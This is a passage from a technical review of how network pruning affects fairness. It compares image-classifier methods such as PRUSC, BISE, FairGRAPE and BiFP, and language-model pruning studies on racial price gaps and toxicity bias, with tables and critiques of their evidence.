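contrastive term = −Σ log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ]

The product z·z⁺ is large when two descriptions are similar, and τ is a constant. The term is small when a blond man's description resembles those of blond women more than those of the dark-haired men in his cluster. Minimizing the term breaks up clusters that are based on gender.

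Le and colleagues compared PRUSC with several methods that do not prune. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced, trains a network to minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss. DFR retrains only the last layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group. SPARE infers groups early in training and then balances them. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. In the ISIC skin images, the spurious cue is a coloured patch that appears beside many benign lesions and no malignant ones. In Waterbirds, it is the background.

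| | Group labels | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 49.7% (90.1%) | 34.4% (86.9%) | 74.9% (91.5%) |
| GroupDRO | Training and settings | 88.7% (93.0%) | 59.0% (87.7%) | 87.0% (90.3%) |
| DFR | Training and settings | 88.3% (91.3%) | 77.7% (87.4%) | 91.5% (93.7%) |
| SPARE | Settings only | 90.3% (91.1%) | – | 91.6% (96.2%) |
| DCWP | None | 73.2% (88.9%) | 45.1% (86.4%) | 66.4% (82.2%) |
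| PRUSC | None | 89.7% (91.0%) | 75.1% (86.1%) | 82.5% (89.4%) |

PRUSC needs less information than the methods that use group labels. It performs about as well as they do on CelebA, but worse on Waterbirds. DCWP did worse in this comparison than in Park and colleagues' own experiments, and on Waterbirds it did worse than ordinary training.

The results for each group, from a smaller network, show who gained:

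| | Test photographs | Dense | PRUSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 285 | 50.2% | 91.2% |
| Dark-haired and other non-blond women | 14,415 | 78.5% | 90.5% |
| Blond women | 4,463 | 98.9% | 89.6% |
| Dark-haired and other non-blond men | 13,391 | 98.9% | 90.8% |

Accuracy rose in the two groups that the cue had harmed and fell in the two that it had helped. Changing the cut-off could not have done this, because a lower cut-off would correctly label more blond men but also mislabel more non-blond women as blond.

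With the rows combined, men's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 90.8%, while women's rose from 83.3% to 90.3%. The gap almost disappeared because women gained about as much accuracy as men lost, rather than through levelling down. About 117 more blond men were labelled correctly, but about 1,085 fewer non-blond men were. GroupDRO also lowered accuracy for blond women and non-blond men, by 5 and 8 points, so much of the lost accuracy probably comes from giving up the cue rather than from pruning.

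Le and colleagues also varied the share of weights that PRUSC removed on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was highest when PRUSC removed about 40% to 50% of the weights. Average accuracy changed little up to 70%, but both measures dropped beyond that.

### Which gains survive without retraining

PRUSC's gain does not. Le and colleagues tested its components separately on CelebA:

| | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
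|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 50.2% | 89.4% |
| Retraining without a mask | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| PRUSC's mask without retraining | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| Mask trained without the contrastive term, then retraining | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| PRUSC's mask, then retraining | 89.6% | 90.1% |

The mask alone left the worst group slightly worse off. Retraining on the balanced subset produced most of the gain, and the mask added about 11 points. The mask seems to make retraining more effective, perhaps because the pruned network is less able to relearn the cue. The contrastive term is essential, since retraining after an ordinary mask did not help.

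BISE, a 2026 method from De Moura Matos and colleagues, provides better evidence for masks alone. It removes whole filters or neurons from a trained network. It weights the training loss so that each combination of label and cue counts equally, and a second term penalizes masks that let an auxiliary classifier predict the cue from the network's internal representation. BISE normally needs labels for the cue, but not a balanced training set.

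The table shows worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the network classifies as toxic or not. The other figures are accuracies on test data in which the cue does not predict the label.

| Task and cue | Dense | Mask alone | Mask and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, gender (CelebA) | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| Toxic comments, mention of a sensitive attribute (CivilComments) | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% |
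| Objects, image corruption that matches 95% of training labels | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Objects, image corruption that matches 99% of training labels | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| Digits, two background colours | 58.2% | 60.3% | 70.6% |

On CelebA, removing about two thirds of the parameters raised average accuracy by 13 points without changing the remaining weights, a gain that levelling down cannot explain. Pruning alone came close to the best of the eight other methods in the comparison, which reached 91.4%. When De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced the gender labels with guesses from a briefly trained network, pruning still reached 87.5%, averaged over the best three runs.

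The other rows show that with a very strong cue or two cues at once, the mask alone did little or nothing, and retraining provided most of the gain. On CivilComments, the result also depended on using validation data to choose the best mask, since the final mask from training reached only 67.9%.

BISE and PRUSC differ in their losses, their use of cue labels and what they remove, so it is unclear why only BISE's mask worked on CelebA without retraining, but BISE's weighted loss is a likely reason. On the coloured digits that De Moura Matos and colleagues also used to test ordinary pruning, a BISE mask trained without the weighting or the penalty on cue information raised accuracy from 88.9% to 91.9%. Weighting the loss raised it to 96.0%, and adding the penalty raised it only to 96.1%.

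### Fair masks in untrained networks

In *Fair Scratch Tickets*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2023) went further than masking without retraining and never trained the weights at all. They started with a ResNet-18 with random weights and gave each weight a score. At each step they kept a fixed share of the weights in every layer, those with the highest scores, and adjusted the scores to reduce a loss. The loss combined classification error with either a penalty on the demographic parity gap or an adversary trained to predict gender.

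This can work because a large enough random network contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that closely approximates any given smaller network. Tang and colleagues prove that if the smaller network is fair and accurate, and few people lie close to its decision boundary, the subnetwork will be nearly as fair and accurate on the training data.

They tested labels such as smiling and blond hair on the face datasets CelebA and LFW, keeping between 5% and 80% of the weights and averaging three runs. On plots of accuracy against the demographic parity gap, masked random networks came close to dense networks trained with the same fairness methods, and sometimes did better. With the fairness penalty, keeping 10% of the weights worked best, because keeping too few left the network with too little capacity and keeping too many left it close to a random one. *Towards Fairness-aware Adversarial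 Network Pruning* (2023) also reports fair subnetworks in untrained networks.

These results show that the choice of which weights to keep can determine both what a network predicts and how fair its predictions are. But choosing the mask here is a form of training, because it uses labelled examples and a fairness objective. The dense networks in the comparison had the same objective, so the results do not show that pruning makes a network fairer. The experiments also included no trained network with an existing gap to repair.

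Demographic parity is also a poor fit for hair colour. Blond hair is so much more common among women than men in the CelebA test photographs that a perfectly accurate classifier would have a gap of about 22 points, and could close it only by making mistakes.

### Whether the cue is still there

A network can stop using a cue while still encoding information about it. Le and colleagues plotted the network's internal representations of portraits of non-blond people, which clustered by gender, age and beard before PRUSC and were mixed together afterwards. This is encouraging, but a two-dimensional plot can hide information that a classifier could still find. A stricter test is to freeze the pruned network and train a new classifier to predict gender from its representations. Le and colleagues leave measuring the retained information to future work.

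In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied this test to unpruned networks that diagnose disease. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and found that the networks' descriptions contained substantial information about age, race and sex. Networks from which these attributes were easier to predict tended to have larger gaps in error rates, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for the combinations of diagnosis and attribute that they report. These correlations do not prove that the networks used the information, as Yang and colleagues point out, but they are a reason to do the stricter test.

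How easily a demographic attribute can be recovered from a network matters even more when the network moves to a new hospital. Methods that discourage the use of demographic cues closed gaps on the original data, from Boston, with little loss of overall performance, though in some cases calibration gaps grew. But in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks with smaller gaps on the original data tended to have larger ones on data from other hospitals. Choosing the network whose internal representations revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest original gap. A mask that narrows a gap but leaves the cue easy to recover may therefore be less reliable in a new setting.

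### Gaps with other causes

Removing weights can expose a useful feature that a cue was overriding, but only if the network has learned that feature. PRUSC improved results for malignant lesions with coloured patches, even though its training data contained no such lesions, because the network had learned to recognize malignant lesions without patches. If a disease looks different on dark skin and the training data contain few examples, there may be no suitable subnetwork to find. De Moura Matos and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on such a subnetwork existing.

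A cue is also harder to remove when few training examples contradict it, because there is little data from which to learn a mask. Park and colleagues tested DCWP on a network that classified portraits as young or old. The training set had 19,104 photographs of young women and older men, but only 96 of young men and older women. DCWP raised accuracy on the rare combinations from 52% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on the common combinations was 99%.

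Some gaps between groups appear only when conditions change. Yang and colleagues describe a network trained on X-rays from Stanford that wrongly cleared sick women and men at nearly the same rate there. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The researchers suggest reducing the effect of the change of hospital on women, which may require data from the new hospital.

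The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. A network that treats being a man as evidence against blond hair will miss more blond men but wrongly label fewer non-blond men as blond. If a group instead has more misses and more false alarms, as group B does in the screening example, a cue that pushes all its members' scores in one direction cannot fully explain the errors. Harder cases or too little data are then more likely causes, and searching for the weights that carry the cue is less likely to help.

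## Pruning under a fairness constraint

People who need a smaller network will prune it whether or not pruning makes it fairer. Several methods are designed to keep the loss of accuracy from falling mostly on one group. They usually leave smaller gaps between groups than ordinary pruning does, but there is much less evidence that the gaps are smaller than the dense model's.

### Keeping each group's share of importance

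FairGRAPE, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2022, scores every weight separately for each group:

importance of weight w to group k = (g(k) × w)²

Here g(k) is the slope of the group's loss, so the score is the square of the slope term in the Taylor expansion. Because squaring removes the sign, a weight whose removal would help a group gets the same score as one whose removal would do equal harm, and the method protects both.

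In each layer, FairGRAPE adds up the weights' importance scores for each group to find that group's share of the total, then chooses which weights to keep so that the shares stay about the same.

| | Importance to group A | Importance to group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Weight 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 (67%) | 6 (33%) |

A method that ranked weights by combined importance would keep weights 1 and 2, and group B's share would drop to 2 out of 13, or 15%. FairGRAPE first keeps weight 1, the most important to group A. Group B is then furthest below its original share, so FairGRAPE next keeps weight 3, the most important to B. B's share is now 4 out of 11, or 36%. After pruning every layer, FairGRAPE retrains the network for five passes through the data and starts another round of pruning.

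Lin and colleagues' figure of up to 90% less disparity seems to come from a network that predicts gender on FairFace, a collection of 97,698 face photographs. At 99% sparsity, the standard deviation of the accuracy losses for men and women was 0.05 points with FairGRAPE and between 0.47 and 0.65 points with four other pruning methods. FairGRAPE reduced accuracy from the dense network's 94.7% to 91.3% for men and from 94.5% to 91.0% for women, so the gap between them grew slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 points.

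The difference between the two comparisons is clearer in the results for predicting race. SNIP, one of the other methods, scores all the weights once from their gradients and prunes in a single step.

| FairFace, 99% sparsity | Dense | FairGRAPE | SNIP | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.0% | 65.1% | 62.3% | 47.9% |
| Black | 83.2% | 80.3% | 80.8% | 77.9% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 59.6% | 47.5% | 44.5% | 8.6% |
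| Middle Eastern | 66.2% | 48.6% | 34.8% | 30.0% |
| Gap between best- and worst-served of all seven groups | 23.6 | 32.8 | 46.0 | 69.7 |

FairGRAPE widened the dense network's gap by nine points, far less than magnitude pruning did. In nine of Lin and colleagues' ten main comparisons, accuracy varied more between groups after FairGRAPE than in the dense network. The exception, gender prediction on UTKFace, was a case of levelling down. The gap narrowed because accuracy fell more for women (from 94.8% to 92.5%) than for men (from 92.4% to 92.0%).

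The magnitude pruning in this comparison was also a weak baseline. Hashemizadeh and colleagues pruned the same type of network to 99% sparsity for the same task, but removed the smallest weights gradually over 15 passes and then retrained the network without using group labels. Overall accuracy was about 65%, the same as with FairGRAPE, but the largest and smallest group losses differed by only 4.2 points, compared with 15.9 for FairGRAPE. The two studies started from different dense networks, so the comparison is not exact, but gradual magnitude pruning seems to have protected the groups better than FairGRAPE, which was designed to protect them.

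FairGRAPE is also slow. Hashemizadeh and colleagues ran its code on UTKFace, which took more than 90 hours on a fast graphics processor. But FairGRAPE can work without group labels. When Lin and colleagues replaced the racial groups with seven clusters of similar images, accuracy losses still varied less between racial groups than with the other four methods.

### Limiting how much more one group can lose

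Hashemizadeh and colleagues set an explicit limit on the harm to each group. They define a group's excess accuracy gap as

ψ(g) = Δ(g) − Δ

where Δ(g) is the group's loss of accuracy from pruning and Δ is the loss over the whole dataset. The constraint is ψ(g) ≤ ε for every group, with a tolerance ε that the user chooses. Suppose that pruning the screening model lowers accuracy from 90% to 85% for group A and from 75% to 64% for group B. The overall loss is 8 points, so B's excess gap is 11 − 8 = 3 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the pruned model fails.

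The constraint takes effect during retraining. Each group has a multiplier, λ(g), which starts at zero and changes at every step:

new λ(g) = the larger of 0 and λ(g) + η × (ψ(g) − ε)

When a group exceeds the limit, its multiplier grows, which gives the group's errors more weight in the training loss. The constant η sets how fast the multiplier changes. A batch of training images may contain very few people from a small group, so the method estimates each group's accuracy from its 40 most recent examples. A single error still changes the estimate by 2.5 percentage points. The constraint adds only a few percent to the training time.

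The table shows the accuracy of networks that predict ethnicity on UTKFace. The pruned networks have 90% sparsity, and their results are averages over five runs.

| | White | Black | Asian | Indian | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, dense | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Training data, ordinary retraining | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Training data, constrained retraining | 95.7% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
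| New data, dense | 90.6% | 87.9% | 88.5% | 80.7% | 29.2% |
| New data, ordinary retraining | 86.5% | 83.3% | 84.2% | 74.6% | 28.8% |
| New data, constrained retraining | 86.6% | 84.2% | 85.6% | 77.7% | 29.1% |

On the training data, the constraint cut the largest excess gap from 8.7 points to 0.8, within the tolerance of 1 point. The Others group gained 9 points over ordinary retraining, while the remaining groups lost 2 to 4. On new photographs, the Others group gained almost nothing. Indian faces improved most clearly, gaining 3 points over ordinary retraining but remaining 3 points below the dense network. No group did better than in the dense network. Hashemizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested, including their own, reduced the disparities caused by pruning when the networks were tested on unseen data.

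They also found that disparities can worsen when developers keep the version of a network with the highest overall accuracy instead of the last one, as is common. With ordinary retraining, this raised the average largest excess gap on new photographs from 2.2 points to 5.3, although the results varied widely between runs.

### Should a pruned model keep the dense model's gaps?

The constraint preserves existing gaps by design. Hashemizadeh and colleagues argue that the harm from pruning is a change relative to a reference model, so a method should control that change directly. They criticize Tran and colleagues for using a penalty that equalizes losses between groups without accounting for how well the dense model served each one. The tolerance ε in Hashemizadeh and colleagues' constraint is also easy to interpret, and a regulator could check it. Setting ε = 1 means that no group loses over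 a point more than the population as a whole.

This constraint is reasonable only if someone has already judged the dense model acceptable. On UTKFace, the dense network misclassifies 71% of new faces in the Others group, and a pruned network can do the same and still satisfy the constraint.

The constraint can even rule out an improvement. Suppose that pruning raises group B's accuracy in the screening example from 75% to 85% and leaves group A's at 90%. Overall accuracy rises by 5 points, so A's excess gap is 0 − (−5) = 5 points and the model fails the constraint, although neither group loses accuracy. If B made up only a tenth of the population, A's excess gap would be 1 point and the model would pass. The method therefore leaves some room for small groups to catch up, but does nothing to promote it. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* instead calls for compression methods that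 prioritize worst-group performance over average performance.

### Methods that aim for a smaller gap

Bi-level Fair Pruning, or BiFP, tries to reduce the pruned model's own accuracy gap, whatever the dense model's gap was. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization*, treat the mask and the weights as two linked problems. The best weights depend on which ones remain, and the quality of a mask depends on how well the remaining weights can adapt to it. BiFP therefore alternates between the two. It adjusts the weights for the current mask, then adjusts the mask while allowing for the effect on the weights. Both steps minimize the classification loss plus a penalty for the gap:

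penalty = average of [ u(s × y × h) / share of the person's group ] − 1

Here h is the network's score, y is the right answer (+1 or −1), and s is +1 for the better-served group and −1 for the other. The function u is smooth and increasing, like log(1 + eᶻ). The product y × h is positive when the network is right, so the penalty falls when the network does better on the worse-served group, but also when it does worse on the better-served one, which only the classification loss counteracts.

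Dai and colleagues tested BiFP on CelebA and LFW with two small networks, ResNet-10 and MobileNet-V2. The networks predicted whether a person had blond hair, bags under the eyes, wavy hair or a big nose. The gaps between men and women generally grew with sparsity under ordinary pruning but stayed small with BiFP. FairGRAPE kept them small only at low sparsity. For blond hair at 80% sparsity, BiFP's accuracy was also 6% higher than the other methods'.

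Every method in this comparison uses pruning, so the results do not show whether BiFP improves on the dense model. A comparison with the dense networks would also need to account for extra data, because Dai and colleagues pruned and retrained on the validation data. The 6% advantage also suggests that the competing methods were weak, since Hooker and colleagues' ordinary pruning lowered accuracy for blond hair by less than a percentage point at 90% sparsity, though on a larger network.

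*Towards Fairness-aware Adversarial Network Pruning* compares its pruned networks with dense ones. Its method adapts adversarial training to pruning by learning a mask that keeps the classifier accurate while preventing a second network, the discriminator, from predicting a person's gender from the classifier's output. The published algorithm updates only the mask and the discriminator, so the remaining weights keep their original values.

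The table gives accuracy, followed by the equalized odds gap in points. The third column shows dense networks with adversarial training. The pruned networks have 80% sparsity, and those in the fourth column come from a similar mask-learning method without a fairness objective.

| Label | Dense | Dense, adversarial training | Pruned for accuracy | Pruned for accuracy and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
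| Attractive (CelebA) | 81.7%, 53.5 | 80.2%, 16.1 | 81.5%, 49.9 | 81.0%, 21.5 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 95.4%, 50.3 | 94.8%, 24.0 | 95.3%, 48.0 | 94.9%, 25.8 |
| Wavy hair (LFW) | 79.6%, 13.0 | 74.0%, 5.4 | 74.8%, 10.9 | 77.6%, 5.8 |
| Young (LFW) | 83.0%, 53.0 | 81.8%, 14.8 | 82.6%, 40.3 | 81.0%, 20.6 |

The fairness-aware mask cut the dense network's gap by about half or more on all four labels and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The masks learned for accuracy alone narrowed the gap much less, so most of the reduction came from the fairness objective. The results do not include separate error rates for men and women, so some of the narrowing may come from worse performance on the group that the dense network served better.

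Adversarial training of the dense network narrowed the gap slightly more than fairness-aware pruning did on every label, although it reduced accuracy more on three of them. People who don't need a smaller network therefore have little reason to prune for fairness. For those who do, it matters whether fairness is addressed before pruning or during it. When the researchers made a dense network fairer and then pruned it for accuracy, the gap for "Attractive" doubled from 16.1 points to 32.6. Learning a fairness-aware mask instead gave a gap of 21.5 points and higher accuracy.

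The same study also tested FairGRAPE at 80% sparsity on a MobileNet-V2 network that predicts the label "Attractive". The equalized odds gap was 52.3 points in the dense network and 51.6 after FairGRAPE, which fits FairGRAPE's aim of preserving the balance between groups.

*Efficient DNN-Powered Software with Fair Sparse Models* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents Ballot, a method that removes neurons for which improving accuracy seems to conflict with improving fairness. Ballot then resets the remaining weights to their starting values and retrains them. If the result is less fair than the dense model, it restores the weights from an early point in training and tries again. The groups are the classes that the network predicts, so they are demographic only when the task is to recognize gender.

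Gao and colleagues report that Ballot improves fairness by an average of 18% to 38% over four other pruning methods at 95% sparsity. Compared with the dense model, the gap between the best and worst class was smaller in three of nine tests and larger in six. For gender classification on CelebA with ResNet-50, the gap was 1.4 points after pruning with Ballot and 1.1 points in the dense network.

In Ballot's published results on two image datasets, all twelve variances in accuracy between classes are exactly twice as large for VGG-16 as for ResNet-50, and every accuracy is 0.05 to 0.07 points higher. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce this pattern, so Ballot's results deserve little weight.

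### How much the mask contributes

Hashemizadeh and colleagues choose the mask by ordinary magnitude pruning, so their method's advantage over ordinary retraining comes entirely from the constraint they impose during retraining.

In FairGRAPE, Lin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of scoring weights by group from that of pruning gradually. They used a MobileNet-V2 pruned to 90% sparsity to predict 39 attributes on CelebA. Even the single-round versions appear to include some retraining.

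| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 91.86% | 91.76% | 0.10 |
| No group scores, one round | 88.86% | 88.17% | 0.69 |
| Group scores, one round | 89.51% | 88.92% | 0.59 |
| No group scores, 22 rounds | 89.54% | 88.99% | 0.55 |
| Group scores, 22 rounds | 91.01% | 90.74% | 0.27 |

Group scores and gradual pruning helped about equally on their own, and more when combined. But the gaps are all below one point, and the test does not isolate the effect of group scores. The rows without group scores have the same or nearly the same accuracies as two other methods in the study, which rank weights by magnitude. The 22-round version also resets the weights to their starting values after each round. So some of FairGRAPE's advantage may come from using gradients or from not resetting the weights.

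In the most informative test, Dai and colleagues removed BiFP's fairness penalty from the mask, the weights or both, using ResNet-10 to predict blond hair on CelebA. Without the penalty on the mask, accuracy fell and the gap between groups grew. Without the penalty on the weights, accuracy stayed about the same, but the gap was larger than with the full method at every sparsity. As sparsity rose, a fairness-aware mask alone was no longer enough to preserve both accuracy and fairness.

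This comes close to testing pruning alone, but in the version with only a fairness-aware mask, the weights continued to train on the ordinary classification loss. That training may have undone some of the mask's benefit or helped the network recover from pruning. The experiment shows that a fairness-aware mask followed by ordinary retraining is not enough at high sparsity.

Fairness-aware adversarial pruning, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged, supports a similar conclusion. For "Attractive", the equalized odds gap was about 22 points at 70% and 80% sparsity but rose to 31 points at 90% and 32 at 95%, compared with 53.5 in the dense network. Accuracy stayed close to 81% throughout. The gap probably widens at high sparsity because a mask that keeps only a few weights has fewer ways to balance the groups, while retraining can still change those weights.

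A fair result may not require a fairness-aware mask. Dai and colleagues also pruned networks with ordinary methods and then retrained them under a fairness constraint. These networks reached accuracy and fairness similar to BiFP's but needed about 17 times as many training steps, so the mask may help partly by making fair retraining faster. However, in a separate comparison at 70% sparsity, BiFP had smaller gaps between groups than these networks at the same accuracy.

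How much the mask and retraining each contribute to the gain depends on the sparsity and on how the method chooses the mask. Up to about 80% sparsity, the mask can provide most of the gain if the method chooses it to reduce the gap between groups directly. At 90% and above, the mask still helps, but the retraining objective matters more. A mask that only preserves the balance between groups, as FairGRAPE's does, is unlikely to improve on the dense model at any sparsity.

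## Pruning experiments on language models that generate text

Language models often give answers that nobody can mark right or wrong, so researchers can't check them against labels as they would a classifier's. If a user asks how much to offer for a used bicycle, many prices are reasonable, and bias becomes visible only when the price changes with the seller's name. In the best result so far, pruning removed nearly all of a price gap between sellers with Black- and white-associated names. The benefit was smaller when the researchers used other kinds of question to choose what to remove. Ordinary pruning has sometimes lowered bias scores but has more often made them worse.

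### Measuring bias without a right answer

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, picking one, and repeating. Researchers can therefore compare its outputs for two prompts that differ only in a name or an identity.

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, compare prices. They ask Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, what to offer a named seller, and calculate

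standardized difference = (average offer for Black-associated names − average offer for white-associated names) / standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much the offers vary within each group. If offers averaged $441 and $500 with a standard deviation of $100, the result would be −0.59, while equal averages would give zero.

Another approach is to measure toxicity, meaning how insulting or harmful a text is. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, give a model prompts that mention different groups and use a separate classifier to rate each continuation from 0 to 1. Their score is

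bias = sum over groups of |average toxicity across groups − toxicity for this group|

Toxicities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three groups give a bias of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If all three were 0.3, the bias would be zero, so levelling down can improve this score too.

Multiple-choice tests create a right answer by withholding information. One question in UnQover describes a woman and a man taking a driving test and asks who is likely to fail. The right answer is "not stated", and naming either person counts as an error. BBQ has similar questions, as well as versions in which the text does supply the answer. For ambiguous questions, it also has a bias score:

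BBQ bias score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all answers

CrowS-Pairs uses the model's probabilities instead of its answers. It contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

### How a damaged model can look fairer

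Text that makes no sense rarely insults one group more than another. A fall in bias therefore means little unless the model can still write, which researchers usually check with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token at each point in a sample of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

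In an extreme case, Dasu and colleagues removed random attention heads from GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model. Its bias fell from 0.399 to 0.168, lower than with any method designed to reduce bias, but its perplexity, originally 36, rose to 54 million.

Multiple-choice scores can mislead in the same way. Guessing on UnQover gives the right answer a third of the time, so a model that usually picks a stereotype would score higher by guessing. In *Debias-SparseGPT*, Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026) pruned several models to 2:4 sparsity, meaning that two of every four weights are zero. On UnQover, Vicuna-1.5-7B rose from 17% to 32%, while Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 73% to 28%. Both moved towards the score for guessing, and their perplexity more than doubled. The damaged Qwen model still looked slightly fairer on CrowS-Pairs, where its score fell from 60.8% to 57.6%.

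The standardized price difference can also mislead, because it depends on how much the offers vary. If the offers in the example above were twice as variable, the score would shrink from −0.59 to about −0.30, although sellers with Black-associated names would still receive $59 less on average.

### Compression as regularization

In *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness* (2022), Guangxuan Xu and Qingyuan Hu compressed GPT-2, an early text generator, by pruning it and by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. They found less toxicity and bias after compression, most consistently with distillation. They suggested that compression acts as regularization, meaning that it keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A model with fewer parameters can store less detail, so it might lose some of the associations between groups and traits that it learned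 in training.

The opposite effect is also possible. A stereotype that is common in the training text is a broad pattern, and a model with limited capacity may retain it while losing information about the people who contradict it. The hypothesis therefore makes no clear prediction without an account of which associations a model stores most easily.

Removing random parts of a model lowered the toxicity gap in all six models that Dasu and colleagues tested, as would be expected if losing parameters weakened demographic associations in general. But perplexity rose by about a quarter or more in five of them, so damage to the models could explain the improvement. In the sixth, GPT-Neo-1.3B, perplexity did not change and the gap fell only from 0.435 to 0.406. All these figures are the best results the researchers saw from random removal, so they overstate its usual effect.

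### Neurons chosen to close a price gap

Ma and colleagues tried to find the neurons responsible for the price gap and switch them off. They used 64 names, each strongly associated with one race, and ran each prompt 100 times per name. From 30 products, they kept the ten with the largest gaps, including a car, a bicycle and a piano.

To score each neuron, they multiplied its activation by its outgoing weights and added up the results over the prompt. They then averaged the scores across the names in each group. They set a neuron to zero, without retraining, if it ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but outside the top 35% for white-associated ones. They scored attention heads by the largest attention weight from any later token to the name.

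The researchers chose what to remove in three ways, using either the prompt on which they tested the model, the prompts for the nine other products, or nine prompts about services, leisure activities and household finance. When they used several prompts, a neuron had to qualify for removal on all of them. The table shows the average standardized difference across the ten products.

| Prompts used to choose what to remove | Neurons | Attention heads |
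|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons chosen for the same product almost eliminated the gap, but more than 60% of it remained when the neurons were chosen from the other situations. Removing attention heads chosen from the other situations had almost no effect. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stores racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in forms specific to each context.

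The rule for selecting neurons makes this conclusion less secure. Because the two cut-offs differ, each single-prompt list includes at least 5% of all neurons, even some that do not distinguish between the groups, such as any that rank 37th in a hundred for both. Requiring a neuron to appear on nine lists leaves fewer to remove. The version based on other situations changed the model least, possibly in part because it removed fewer neurons. A comparison that removed equal numbers of neurons, some of them at random, would help to separate these explanations.

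The overlap between lists is more direct evidence. Only about 12% to 16% of the neurons on a list from another situation were also on the list for a given product, and some of that overlap would occur by chance.

At least 98% of the pruned model's answers were still prices within the dense model's range, but this does not show whether the model could still do other tasks. A change in the variability of prices probably does not explain the narrower gap between groups, since a measure that compares the full price distributions gave similar results. The standardized scores do not show whether offers rose for one group or fell for the other.

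### A search over attention heads

FASP, which Zayed and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests attention heads one at a time. It switches off a head, measures the change in bias and perplexity, and switches it back on. It protects the heads that matter most for perplexity, then removes the others whose absence reduced bias most. Because heads interact, as weights do, the effect of removing several together can differ from what these separate tests predict.

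Attention Pruning, the method of Dasu and colleagues, searches over combinations instead. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads and therefore 2^1,024 possible masks, and testing a single mask took about 13 minutes. The researchers worked around this as follows:

1. Prune the model with thousands of random masks and record the bias and perplexity of each.
2. Train two small networks to predict these figures from the mask.
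3. Start from a random mask and repeatedly add or remove one head, using the predictions to judge each change.
4. Apply the best mask to the real model and measure the result.

The search minimizes

cost = ε × predicted bias + (1 − ε) × predicted perplexity

where ε sets the importance of bias. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It accepts one that raises the cost by E with probability exp(−E/T), where T gradually falls, so that the search can escape a poor starting region before settling down. Each prediction takes a third of a millisecond, but collecting the data and training the predictors for Llama-2-7B took about 1,900 hours of graphics processor time.

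The table gives bias on prompts about gender, followed by perplexity. None of these models was retrained.

| Model | Dense | Best random removal | FASP | Attention Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428, 65.3 | 0.333, 100.7 | 0.310, 78.2 | 0.288, 74.9 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402, 43.6 | 0.292, 56.3 | 0.270, 58.1 | 0.255, 52.1 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399, 35.6 | 0.168, 54 million | 0.221, 47.2 | 0.241, 41.9 |
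| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.435, 17.4 | 0.406, 17.4 | 0.339, 19.4 | 0.285, 18.5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.446, 11.7 | 0.379, 14.6 | 0.288, 13.2 | 0.264, 13.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400, 6.8 | 0.377, 9.5 | 0.342, 6.8 | 0.316, 7.2 |

Attention Pruning cut bias by 21% to 41% relative to the dense model but raised perplexity by 6% to 19%. It beat FASP on both measures in four of the six models, though often by a small margin. On GPT-2, for example, the difference in bias was 0.015, less than the variation of about 0.02 between runs. FASP also reduced bias in Llama-2-7B without a measurable rise in perplexity.

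When attention heads were removed from GPT-2 at random, the best random mask achieved three quarters of the reduction that Attention Pruning did, at a somewhat higher perplexity. On the three largest models, the best random mask achieved between a fifth and two fifths, so the choice of heads clearly mattered there. These results do not include the toxicity for each group, so it is unclear whether toxicity fell for the groups where it had been highest.

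### Zeroing neurons without knowing their direction

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, made far smaller changes. They compared a model's activations on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "old" and "young", and scored each neuron by

score = average over pairs of |mean activation on one prompt − mean activation on the other|

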